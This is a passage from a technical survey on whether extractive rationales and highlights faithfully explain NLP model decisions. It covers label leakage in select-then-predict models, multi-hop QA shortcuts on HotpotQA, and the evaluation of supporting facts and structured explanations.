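2. An extractor scores each word by that classifier's attention or gradients and keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
3. A new predictor learns the task from the extracts alone.

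The next table shows macro F1, the average F1 across labels, for the best variant of each method. SST here has only two labels.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

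FRESH was also more consistent. On SST, one REINFORCE variant scored from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random seed, while the best FRESH variants stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Jain and colleagues found that the jointly trained models tended to select either all of the text or none of it, so they forced every method to select the same length before comparing them. This makes the comparison fair on length, but it tests the joint models on selections they would not otherwise have made.

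### What "faithful by construction" covers

Jain and colleagues argue that FRESH is faithful by construction because the extract "was the only text available to the predictor". The scores in step 2 don't have to reflect what the first classifier used. If attention picks a poor set of words, the new predictor will be less accurate, but those words will still be its only input.

This guarantee is stronger than anything deletion scores can provide, but it covers only the predictor, and the selector processes the whole text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show why it selected a particular rationale, or how the predictor gets from the rationale to the label. The second gap is the familiar problem of combining facts, since the guarantee doesn't cover what the predictor does with "1950" and "1962".

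The first gap is more serious because the selector may determine the label before the predictor receives any text. Label leakage occurs when the selector encodes that label in the words it selects or the pattern they form.

### A label in one word

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives the simplest example. The selector predicts the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word for one label and the last word for the other. In the film-review task, it would keep "this" if the review were positive and "it" if it were negative. The predictor learns to infer the label from which end of the text the word came from, so it is right whenever the selector is.

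A single word at either end of the text has one switch, so with the earlier weights its penalty is 0.0009, half that of "extraordinarily horrendous". If both selections allow equally accurate predictions, training favors the meaningless one.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for selectors and predictors that are trained together. They assume that the text fully determines the label, that there are at least as many words as possible labels, and that the penalty grows with every word kept. Under these assumptions, the best solution keeps at most one word, whose position identifies the label. When the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities. The film review's 65,536 masks could convey the selector's confidence quite precisely.

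The proof describes the best possible solution, which training may never reach. The selectors for beer reviews usually kept recognizable phrases. But Jethani and colleagues also show that a selector can leak the answer in practice. They trained one to pass on a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel gives almost no information about whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, so the pixel's position must have encoded the answer.

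Jethani and colleagues describe a second failure, which matters for answers that combine several facts. In some tasks, one feature determines which other features count. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant scan, then pass on only that scan. The predictor infers from the type of scan which rule to apply. They prove that the best solution omits such features whenever each branch uses a different set of evidence.

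The same could happen in text. Suppose a loan rule uses a parent's income for applicants under 18 and the applicant's own income for everyone else. The selector could keep "parent's income: 40,000" and drop the applicant's age, which determines whose income the rule uses. The prediction would be right, and the highlight would look sensible despite the omission.

### Reading the decision from the mask

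Jacovi and Goldberg tested for leakage in trained text models by giving a separate classifier only the mask, without any words, and having it predict the model's decision. IMDB and Elec contain film and electronics reviews, and 20News contains newsgroup posts on twenty topics. All figures are percentages, and a dash means that they could not train one of the models successfully.

| Mask from | SST | AG News | IMDB | Evidence Inference | 20News | Elec |
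|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| REINFORCE | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 | – | 60.8 |
| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – | 9.5 | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 | 11.1 | 58.4 |

The masks of the jointly trained models usually revealed more than those of FRESH, as expected if joint training encourages a code. FRESH trains its parts separately, so the extractor is never rewarded for helping the predictor. But predictions from its masks also beat chance on every dataset. Its predictor learns from the extracts, so it could pick up any pattern the scoring happens to leave in them.

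The results show that the masks contain information about the decisions, but not that the predictor uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that "there is no guarantee that it doesn't".

A selector that marks only real evidence could also produce a mask that reveals the label. For example, negative reviews might put their complaints near the end, so the marks would fall there too. A mask is also as long as its text, so its length could help predict the topic if some topics have longer articles than others.

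In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decisions from the number of words in the rationale and its counts of capital letters, commas and a few other characters. As a baseline, they used the same counts from the full text, which involves no selector. On AG News, the baseline reached 41.4%, where chance is 25%. The counts from the REINFORCE rationales raised this to 46.8%, and those from FRESH to 43.3%. On IMDB, the baseline was 51.2%, compared with 57.8% for REINFORCE and 52.5% for FRESH. Selection therefore adds some information of this kind, but only a few points' worth. On AG News, this is much less than the gap between the rationale scores and chance.

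A more direct test would change the predictor's input, either by keeping the mask and replacing the marked words with neutral ones, or by keeping the words and moving them to different positions. If the predicted label depended on the positions, the predictor would be relying on a code.

### Ordinary words that carry a decision

Ordinary words can leak the selector's decision, just as punctuation and strange positions can. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran, the selector decides because of "Iran" but gives the predictor "disappointed", which any reader would accept as a reason. They call this a dominant selector.

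Selection can leak the label by changing how well a word predicts it. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 1,000 reviews, half of them negative and half positive ("you won't be disappointed"). The word alone doesn't help predict the label. But if a selector that has already classified each review keeps the word in 450 of the negative reviews and 50 of the positive ones, the predictor receives it from 500 reviews, 90% of them negative. The predictor correctly learns that "disappointed" is a strong sign of a negative label, but this is true only of the selector's output. Cleaning the data wouldn't remove the correlation, because the original reviews don't contain it.

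In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct a rationale model whose selection reveals the decision. An ordinary classifier first classifies the full text as positive or negative. A selector then keeps the first word if the decision was positive and the first two words if it was negative, and a predictor learns to recover the decision from the number of words kept. This system is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and no easier to understand.

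They then disguise it by changing the selector to keep the three most positive words in the text after a positive decision and the three most negative after a negative one. Finally, they train a single network to imitate the classifier and the selector together. The result has the standard two-part design and highlights plausible words, so inspecting the highlights wouldn't reveal that a hidden classifier still makes every decision.

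Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a decision only if people understand how the selector chose it. They compare rationales to the internal features that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Those features also determine the output, and similar images have similar features, but researchers rarely call them an explanation because the process that produces them is opaque. The comparison is a little unfair to rationales, since a reader can at least see that the predictor received "disappointed" and not "Iran". But as the comparison shows, the guarantee does not cover how the selector chose the rationale.

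### Small changes in wording

The constructed system shows only what is possible, so Zheng and colleagues also examined two trained models, one using REINFORCE and one using HardKuma. In sentences from SST, they replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a close synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment. In all 91, they thought the original rationale still supported the prediction.

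Zheng and colleagues then looked at replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for REINFORCE, usually by one word. For REINFORCE, 78.3% of these changes were at the replaced word, compared with only 29.6% for HardKuma. Many of HardKuma's other changes were five or more words away.

They also showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten of a model's real selections, then asked them to match rationales to sentences before and after a replacement. The students got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

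The results show that people who had seen these selectors at work couldn't predict what they would select, and the highlight doesn't explain why a model marked one adjective and skipped another. But the results don't show that the selectors were sending a code. A sentence may contain several equally good words, and a selector that scores them almost equally could switch between them after any small change. The HardKuma figure may also exaggerate the instability, because Zheng and colleagues counted any word with a weight above zero as selected, so a change from 0 to 0.05 counts.

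### Checking what the selector leaves behind

If the selector keeps only "it" from the film review, "extraordinarily horrendous" is still in the remaining text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to detect codes. It adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector dropped. The selector then minimizes:

L_p + λ max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + penalties for length and scatter

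L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's. The middle term is zero only if the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least h. If the selector leaves the real evidence out of the rationale, the complement predictor can use it, so L_c falls and the middle term penalizes the selector.

A review that calls a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross" shows the effect. A selector that received the predicted label as an extra input, without a complement predictor, chose ". looks", "no" and "no". With the complement predictor, the model chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

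*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also proves that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection is a best solution for this objective. But Zheng and colleagues point out that such a selection can still contain a code. Their selector could keep all the real evidence plus the first one or two words of the text. The remainder would contain nothing useful to the complement predictor, while the predictor could ignore the evidence and use only whether one or two opening words were selected. All three requirements hold as long as the length limit has room for two extra words, and the highlight would look better than before.

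The complement predictor would probably also miss the applicant's age in the loan example. If age alone is a weak predictor of who gets a loan, finding it in the dropped text barely helps. The complement predictor can detect leftover evidence that is predictive by itself, but not a leftover fact that matters only in combination with the ones the selector kept.

### A predictor that never meets the selector

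Jethani and colleagues prevent the selector from passing the label to the predictor through its choice of features. Their method, REAL-X, first trains a predictor on randomly masked inputs, removing each feature with probability one half, as in their test EVAL-X. With enough data and capacity, this predictor learns how likely each label is given any subset of features. REAL-X then trains a new selector to choose features from which this fixed predictor can predict the label.

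Because the selector had no part in choosing the training examples for such a predictor, "it" at the end of a review carries no information about the label. Neither does "disappointed" if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. The rationale in the loan example also improves, because the predictor can't reliably determine that the parent's income is the one that counts without the applicant's age, so the selector benefits from including it.

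A fixed predictor ensures that the selected words are real evidence for the label, but not that the selector chose the label because of them. A selector that has decided because of "Iran" can still pass on a different word that really is more common in negative reviews. Hsia and colleagues' trick for defeating EVAL-X relied on the same weakness.

### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's solution, predict-select-verify, makes the early decision explicit. It is the procedure described earlier, which verifies a highlight against a label predicted from the full text. The selector can't influence a decision that has already been made, so it has nothing to leak. The procedure also avoids the loss of accuracy seen on SST, where F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81, nearly doubling the error.

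Many selections would pass the check, so Jacovi and Goldberg choose among them by asking why the model predicted its label rather than a particular alternative. The user names the alternative and marks text that seems to support it. If the model predicts the alternative from this text, a search finds the fewest extra words that bring back the original label.

In one example, the model classified a news story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology, although the correct label was business. Given only the body of the story, it answered "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the answer back to science and technology. A single highlight would not show that each of these words is enough by itself when added to the body. Similarly, in the two-cue example, scoring several selections distinguished rules that a single selection could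 not.

Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the model on texts with missing words, where its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated part of this problem by including randomly highlighted texts in training, the same kind of remedy that Hase and colleagues tested for deletion scores. The objection still applies to models without such training. Zheng and colleagues would rather keep selection before prediction and make the selector understandable, but they don't offer a method.

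### Summary or evidence

The two designs offer different guarantees, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe by distinguishing highlights as summaries from highlights as evidence. A summary comes before the decision, doesn't depend on what the decision will be, and contains everything that informed it. Evidence comes afterwards and only has to support the decision.

They illustrate the difference with a mixed review of a plastic book holder, which the reviewer finds sturdy but slightly too expensive. Two imaginary select-then-predict models both label the review positive. One marks only the word "nice", and the other marks enough of the review to serve as a summary. A user who wants to check whether sturdiness affected the decision can't tell from "nice", because that model's selector clearly weighed other parts of the review first. The longer selection answers the question only if its selector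 was really summarizing, though it appears to answer it either way.

One way to tell a summary from evidence for an answer is to ask whether the selection would be the same if the answer were different. If the question is which of two people is older, a summary should contain both birth years, whoever is older. Evidence that the claim "both were born before 1900" is false could be just one of the birth years, if it is 1900 or later.

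The selector in a select-then-predict model learns from the labels, so nothing prevents it from making the prediction itself. Readers will often mistake its highlight for a summary because the selection comes first. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a real summarizer would need a selector with no access to the task, and that no model had one when they wrote. Such a selector would also have to keep anything that might matter, which for the loan applicant means the age and both incomes, without access to the rule.

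Neither promise fits well when a label depends on the absence of something. Suppose a selector keeps "have a good one" from a harmless comment and the predictor answers "no attack". Those words don't rule out an insult elsewhere in the comment. The predictor can be confident only because this selector would have selected an insult if it had found one. The real reason for the answer is therefore how the selector chooses text, even if nobody intended its choices to encode the label and both parts work as planned.

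A predictor trained on random masks cannot rely on such habits, so the selector would have to keep almost the whole comment to make it confident that the comment contains no insult. Predict-select-verify avoids the leak because the predictor receives the whole comment before predicting, but verifying a highlight of a harmless comment is still uninformative.

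## Tests on questions that need several facts

A select-then-predict model limits the text its predictor reads, but the selection doesn't show how the predictor uses that text. Researchers study this with multi-hop questions, whose answers are supposed to depend on information from two or more passages.

### A HotpotQA question and its supporting facts

In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowd workers. Each worker read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that required both, and marked the supporting facts needed to answer it. For a bridge question, one article links to the other, and the reader usually has to identify an entity in one paragraph before looking it up in the other. A comparison question asks about two similar things, such as two bands.

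One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs have eight sentences, and the worker marked five:

| Sentence | Article | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to Olympus | This is the only album by the band Malfunkshun. |
| 2 | Return to Olympus | It came out after the band had broken up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone), had died. |
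| 4 | Mother Love Bone | Mother Love Bone was a rock band from Seattle. |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Frontman Andrew Wood helped to make the group successful. |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of the band's first album, "Apple". |

In the standard test, a system receives these two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are paragraphs that share words with the question. It has to return an answer and a set of supporting facts. Yang and colleagues score the two together by multiplying their precisions and their recalls:

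joint P = P(answer) × P(facts)

joint R = R(answer) × R(facts)

joint F1 = 2 × joint P × joint R / (joint P + joint R)

Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 2, 7 and 8. The answer is perfect, and three of the four selected sentences are among the five supporting facts. Joint precision is 0.75, joint recall is 0.6 and joint F1 is 0.67. If the system answers "rock band Malfunkshun" instead, only one of its three answer words is right, so joint precision drops to 0.25 and joint F1 to 0.35. A wrong answer gets 0 even if the supporting facts are perfect.

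The 2018 baseline had an answer F1 of 58.3, a supporting-fact F1 of 66.7 and a joint F1 of 40.9. On a sample of 1,000 questions, crowd workers reached a joint F1 of 82.6. The baseline's answer F1 rose to 67.0 when it was given only the marked sentences as context, which shows that they contain useful evidence.

The joint score multiplies the results of separate checks on the answer and the selected sentences, so it doesn't test whether the system used those sentences to answer. The baseline learned the two tasks with a partly shared network and could do well on both without basing its answer on the sentences it selected.

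The Malfunkshun question also has a shortcut. The first paragraph names a band whose singer was later in Mother Love Bone and died. A reader can answer from that paragraph alone and ignore the clause about "Apple", even though three of the five supporting facts are in the second paragraph.

### Answering from one paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how well such shortcuts work. Their BERT model reads each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it can't combine information from two of them. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

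This model reached an answer F1 of 67.1. The best system in the comparison, which could read across paragraphs, scored 69.8, but on a different set of test questions.

People can take the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs. A different group scored 82.1 without one of the two paragraphs that each question was written for.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough. They excluded four for wrong or ambiguous answers.

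| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question really needs both paragraphs | 27 |
| The distractors are too weak | 35 |
| Part of the question is enough to find the answer | 26 |
| The question never combined two facts | 8 |

One question with weak distractors asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to combine two paragraphs, one saying that the reserve protects bonobos and another saying that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

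Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of their questions could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. Their sample included comparison questions, but the estimates probably differ more because the two groups counted different things. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning that a question calls for, while Min and colleagues asked what a reader with these ten paragraphs could skip. The number of facts needed therefore depends on both the question and its context, and a list of supporting facts written for the question alone may include unnecessary ones.

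Comparison questions that clearly need both paragraphs, like the earlier one about the director and the composer, are a fairer test of combining facts than most bridge questions. Min and colleagues used rules to sort comparison questions and found that 45% are of this kind, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The single-paragraph model scored 54.5 F1 on these, which is close to chance.

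Min and colleagues also tried to fix the bridge questions by choosing distractors that their model misidentified as the right paragraph. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after the model trained on distractors chosen the same way and learned new, or at least better, shortcuts.

### Testing whether a model connects the facts

If a model that can read only one paragraph does well on these questions, that shows shortcuts exist, but not that a model with access to all ten paragraphs takes them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test that works on any model. It tests for what they call disconnected reasoning, which means handling the supporting facts separately, without using one to select or interpret another.

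Their example is a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and another is that India became independent in 1947. A model that connects them uses the year in one to find the other. A disconnected model looks separately for any sentence about a country's independence and any sentence about the start of the Cold War.

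With two supporting facts, the test has four steps:

1. Remove the Cold War fact and record the model's answer, its confidence and the facts it selects.
2. Put that fact back, remove the independence fact, and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and pool the two sets of selected facts.
4. Compare this combined output with the correct answer and the correct supporting facts.

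Suppose the model answers "India" with confidence 0.8 in step 1 and "Korea" with confidence 0.3 in step 2 (both figures are invented). The combined answer is "India". The model never had both facts at once, so it got this right without needing to connect them.

For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on this test. The lower score is the part of the model's performance that disconnected reasoning can explain, and they attribute the rest to using several facts together. Three supporting facts can be divided into two groups in three ways, and four facts in seven (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 for n facts). Success on any one division counts as disconnected reasoning.

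XLNet, a large language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could explain 54.4 of those points, which leaves 17.5 unexplained. A much simpler network scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points unexplained. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the simpler network by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from using facts together.

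They checked the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't combine facts from different paragraphs. It scored nearly the same on the test as on the original questions, as it should.

Selecting the right supporting facts was no more reliable as evidence of reasoning. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the inputs with missing facts and pooled its selections, it reached an F1 of 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences, compared with a sentence F1 of 83.9 in the ordinary test. A system can therefore find most of the sentences people marked without relating them to one another. This is the most direct evidence in this area against treating a correct highlight as a sign that the model combined the facts in it.

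The test removes text, as deletion scores do, so the models might have done worse simply because the inputs were unfamiliar. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues also trained the models briefly on 1% or 5% of the altered examples, and the results barely changed. Removing whole paragraphs also leaves grammatical text, unlike removing single words.

A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is background knowledge. A model that learned in training when the Cold War started can answer "India" without the first fact while still connecting the two dates. The test would wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning. Models trained on more text learn more such facts, so a high disconnected score for a current language model would be harder to interpret than XLNet's.

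### Making the missing fact matter

Trivedi and colleagues also changed the task to make shortcuts less useful. They turned each HotpotQA question into three examples. One contains both supporting facts, and the other two each lack one of them. The model has to predict whether each context is sufficient, and its answer gets credit only if all three predictions are correct.

A disconnected model has trouble here because it doesn't check whether the facts fit together. If the Cold War sentence is missing, it may instead pick a sentence about a war that started in 1950, even though that date doesn't match India's independence in 1947.

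The single-paragraph version of XLNet dropped from 67.4 to 44.1 F1 on the changed task. Annotators checked 115 questions for an unmarked paragraph that could replace a removed one and found only two cases, so mislabeled examples can't explain most of the drop. But 44.1 is still high for a model that can't connect paragraphs. A high score also wouldn't show how a model relates the facts, which Trivedi and colleagues say is beyond the scope of their test.

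*MuSiQue* (2021) builds its questions from the bottom up instead. It starts with questions that each need one fact and links them so that the answer to one appears in the next. The Malfunkshun question would become:

1. Which member of Mother Love Bone died just before "Apple" came out? (Andrew Wood.)
2. What was the former band of [answer 1]? (Malfunkshun.)

Linking questions doesn't guarantee that answering them takes several steps, so the dataset's builders then keep combinations that seem to require every step. They also record the sub-questions, their answers and the supporting paragraphs. *BRIEF* (2024) uses language models to compose questions. It warns that the results can look complex without requiring several steps, so it filters and checks them.

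*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses MuSiQue's structure. A model answers the sub-questions in order and receives its own earlier answers each time. This produces "Andrew Wood" as an explicit intermediate result, which a highlight can't do unless it also identifies what those words are for. The evaluation covers 2,417 questions (1,252 with two steps, 760 with three and 405 with four). It scores only the final answer, so a correct result doesn't guarantee that the intermediate ones were right.

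### One sentence against two

If an answer depends on two sentences, a model allowed to select two should do better than a model allowed to select only one. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) compared these two kinds of model on ERASER datasets in *Why do you think that?*.

The single-sentence model splits a document into sentences and runs BERT on each one separately, paired with the question or claim. It predicts a label and a confidence for each sentence, then outputs the label with the highest confidence. During training, the error from each sentence is weighted by its confidence, so the model can reduce the total error by assigning high confidence to sentences that give the right label, without anyone marking them.

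The two-sentence model also handles pairs of sentences. It still encodes each sentence separately, then merges each pair by keeping the larger value at every position in their vectors.

The table gives the label F1, averaged over the classes, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. "With marks" means the model also learned from human-marked rationales.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
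| BERT on the full text | 90.2 ± 0.4 | 67.3 ± 1.3 |
| One sentence | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 65.2 ± 3.5 |
| Up to two sentences | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |
| One sentence, with marks | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 67.4 ± 0.4 |
| Up to two sentences, with marks | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 65.5 ± 3.6 |

For models trained without marks, allowing a second sentence added 0.5 points on FEVER and 1.5 on MultiRC. With only three runs per model, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.5 and 2.5 points, so both could easily be due to chance. On MultiRC, allowing a second sentence lowered the score for models trained with marks.

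FEVER couldn't have shown much of a gain, because about 99% of its training examples need only one sentence. MultiRC is the relevant test, since all its questions need at least two. But the two-sentence model trained without marks selected a pair in at most 1.3% of cases, which Glockner and colleagues attribute partly to the crude way it merges sentences. Because both models in the comparison mostly selected one sentence, the result doesn't show that pairs are no better than single sentences.

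The more informative result compares the single-sentence model with an ordinary BERT model that read the full text. Glockner and colleagues ran the single-sentence model with three seeds and grouped the MultiRC test examples by how many of the three runs got each one right. They then measured how well the BERT model did on each group.

| Single-sentence runs that were right | Examples | F1 of BERT on the full text |
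|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 |

The full-text model did well only on examples where one sentence was enough. If it had been combining sentences, it should have done well on at least some of the examples in the last row. But that row may include mislabeled examples, and the two models probably share other weaknesses because both started from the same version of BERT.

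Much of the shortcut was word overlap. The models tended to label a candidate answer true if a single sentence shared many words with it. A simple classifier that used only one sentence's word overlap with the question and with the answer reached an F1 of 58.1 on the test set.

When Glockner and colleagues removed all the marked sentences from the documents, BERT still identified 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. BERT apparently defaults to "false" when it finds no support for an answer. A highlight for such an answer can look reasonable even though the model would have given the same label without it.

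Film reviews gave the opposite result. Without marks, the single-sentence model had an F1 of 53.3, compared with 90.1 for BERT on the full text. One negative review praises the actors and a subplot for several sentences before concluding that the film fails. Each sentence of praise is a good reason for "positive" if read alone, so the model has to weigh the praise against the verdict. Training with marks raised the F1 to 85.6 by teaching the model which sentences state the overall judgment. The writer has already combined the evidence in those sentences, so marks can spare the model from having to do so.

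### From marked sentences to a tree

Several datasets record some of the relations that marked sentences leave out:

- R4C adds chains of short statements to HotpotQA questions, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. According to Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, it has three explanations per question, and 68% of them contain two statements.
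- QED, from 2020, links phrases in a question to phrases in a passage that refer to the same thing, and identifies a sentence from which the answer follows.
- eQASC contains ten candidate pairs of facts for each science question, with people's judgments on whether each pair leads to the answer. Only 26% were valid.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA includes annotated evidence for the reasoning path as well as supporting facts, as *Locate Then Ask* (2022) explains.
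- EntailmentBank, the dataset of Dalvi and colleagues, adds new sentences that state the intermediate conclusions.

For the Malfunkshun question, the highlight is sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, while an explanation in R4C's form might be three statements: Andrew Wood was the frontman of Mother Love Bone; Andrew Wood died just before the release of "Apple"; and Andrew Wood was the lead singer of Malfunkshun. These statements make clear that "Wood" and "Andrew Wood" are the same person and that he connects the two bands.

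A tree also records which facts produce which conclusion:

1. Sentences 4 and 6 give conclusion A: Andrew Wood was the frontman of Mother Love Bone.
2. Conclusion A and sentence 7 give conclusion B: the member who died just before "Apple" came out was Andrew Wood.
3. Sentences 1 and 2 give conclusion C: Andrew Wood sang in Malfunkshun before he was in Mother Love Bone.
4. Conclusions B and C give the answer: that member's former band was Malfunkshun.

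A reader can check each step for mistakes, such as treating the later band as the former one. The five marked sentences would be the same with or without that mistake.

But the tree may describe reasoning the model didn't do. A model that reads only the first paragraph needs conclusion C and can skip A and B. One could test for this by editing sentences 6 and 7 so that another member of Mother Love Bone died before the release. If the model still answered "Malfunkshun", the branch leading to B would have had no effect on its answer. Structured explanations can show how facts combine, but their faithfulness needs the same kind of testing as a highlight's.

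### A short summary in place of the sentences

*Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the selected sentences with a short, newly written summary. One model writes the summary from the question and the paragraphs, and a second model answers from the summary alone. As with a select-then-predict model, we can be sure what text the second model received, but not how the first model chose what to include.

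One question is which novel was the basis for a film in which Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa. The two supporting sentences have 77 words, and the second begins with "His film roles" without naming the actor. The 21-word summary states that Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in *The Golden Compass* and that the film is based on the novel *Northern Lights*.

Inoue and colleagues first compared explanations written or marked by people. Five crowd workers judged whether each explanation was enough to answer its question and also had to answer it correctly. They found HotpotQA's supporting facts sufficient for 72 of 100 questions and R4C's written explanations sufficient for 90.

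The failures had little to do with combining facts, so they are weaker evidence against extraction than they seem. All the insufficient highlights contained the answer, but they depended on text outside the selection, for instance to identify the person a pronoun referred to. Marking the earlier mention of the name, or displaying the highlight within its paragraph, would solve many of these cases.

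The difference was much smaller for explanations produced by models:

| | Selected sentences | Written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Input length divided by explanation length | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Judged sufficient, of 200 | 140 | 145 |
| Answer F1 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| Correct answers from insufficient explanations | 27 | 17 |

A gain of five sufficient explanations out of 200 is too small to mean much. The summaries' clear advantage is that they were about a third as long as the selections. Answer F1 was slightly lower with the summaries. Inoue and colleagues think this is because longer selections leave more clues for disconnected reasoning, and the last row fits that explanation.

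Summaries also introduce errors that a selection can't make. Of 30 summaries judged insufficient, 13 didn't contain the answer and 3 omitted the fact that links the two things in the question. One gave a game's release year as 1996 when the text said 1987. (Five of the 30 were actually fine, and the dataset or the crowd workers were at fault.)

Even a good summary only gives the facts. Inoue and colleagues say their system "does not explain the inference process" and suggest that future work explain how the facts combine. For a question about who was born first, the summary gives both dates of birth, and the reader has to compare them, just as with a highlight.

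### Good explanations that match no reference

Longer explanations are also harder to score, because there are more ways to explain the same answer. Jansen and colleagues studied this with science exam questions whose explanations combine an average of six facts and as many as sixteen.

One question is what is most likely to happen when trees are cleared from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that roots are part of a plant, that plant roots inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model's explanation was that tree roots decrease erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This was a good explanation, but automatic scoring gave it no credit because it shared no facts with the reference.

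To see how common this was, three science teachers rated about 29 candidate facts for each of 4,400 questions. They found 80,600 relevant facts that the reference explanations didn't include, or about 18 per question. Adding these ratings improved the automatic scores, but compared with a full manual check, automatic scoring still underestimated the relevance of the facts in an explanation by up to 29% and the completeness of whole explanations by up to 36%. The 36% is presumably in percentage points, because Jansen and colleagues also report that automatic scoring missed at least half of the complete explanations for every model.

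The teachers found it difficult to rate a fact without the rest of the explanation, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.46). For example, "Removing an inhibitor causes that process to happen" is useful only alongside a fact that names the inhibitor. Whether a fact belongs depends on the others, so more ratings of single facts can't fully solve the problem.

HotpotQA's two-fact questions leave less room for alternative explanations, but its supporting-fact scores have a milder form of the same weakness. Crowd workers matched another worker's answer and supporting facts exactly on only 52.3% of questions, although their joint F1 was 82.6. A model can therefore score well by matching the reference without connecting any facts, or score poorly despite giving a valid explanation that the reference doesn't contain.

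### Links between spans

Trees and summaries add sentences that are not in the input. An explanation can instead stay within the input and show which parts of it the model uses together. This is the best available defense of extractive explanations, because it answers the objection that a flat highlight presents every marked passage as independent.

The Cold War question shows what such a method can add. Imagine one model that connects the two facts and another that answers "India" whenever it finds the independence fact. In this idealized case, the table gives the probability of "India":

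| Facts in the input | Connecting model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Independence only | 0 | 1 |
| Cold War only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Highlighting both facts gets perfect scores for both models, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1. An interaction score tells them apart:

interaction = p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

This value is 1 for the connecting model (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) and 0 for the shortcut model (1 − 1 − 0 + 0). An explanation could therefore show the two sentences joined by a line for the connecting model, and only the sentence about independence for the shortcut model. Trivedi and colleagues' tests use much the same inputs and also compare a model's behavior with and without each fact.

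The same limitation applies here. A model that already knows when the Cold War began would have an interaction of 0 even if it compared the two years, because one of the facts it connects is outside the input.

Methods differ in which links between parts of a text they can find. Hierarchical attribution scores single words, then joins neighbouring words into phrases and scores those. This works well for phrases such as "never fails" but less well for two sentences in different paragraphs. The SPEX method can find groups whose parts are far apart, but it needs thousands of runs of the model. When researchers already have a pair of sentences in mind, four runs are enough to test that pair.

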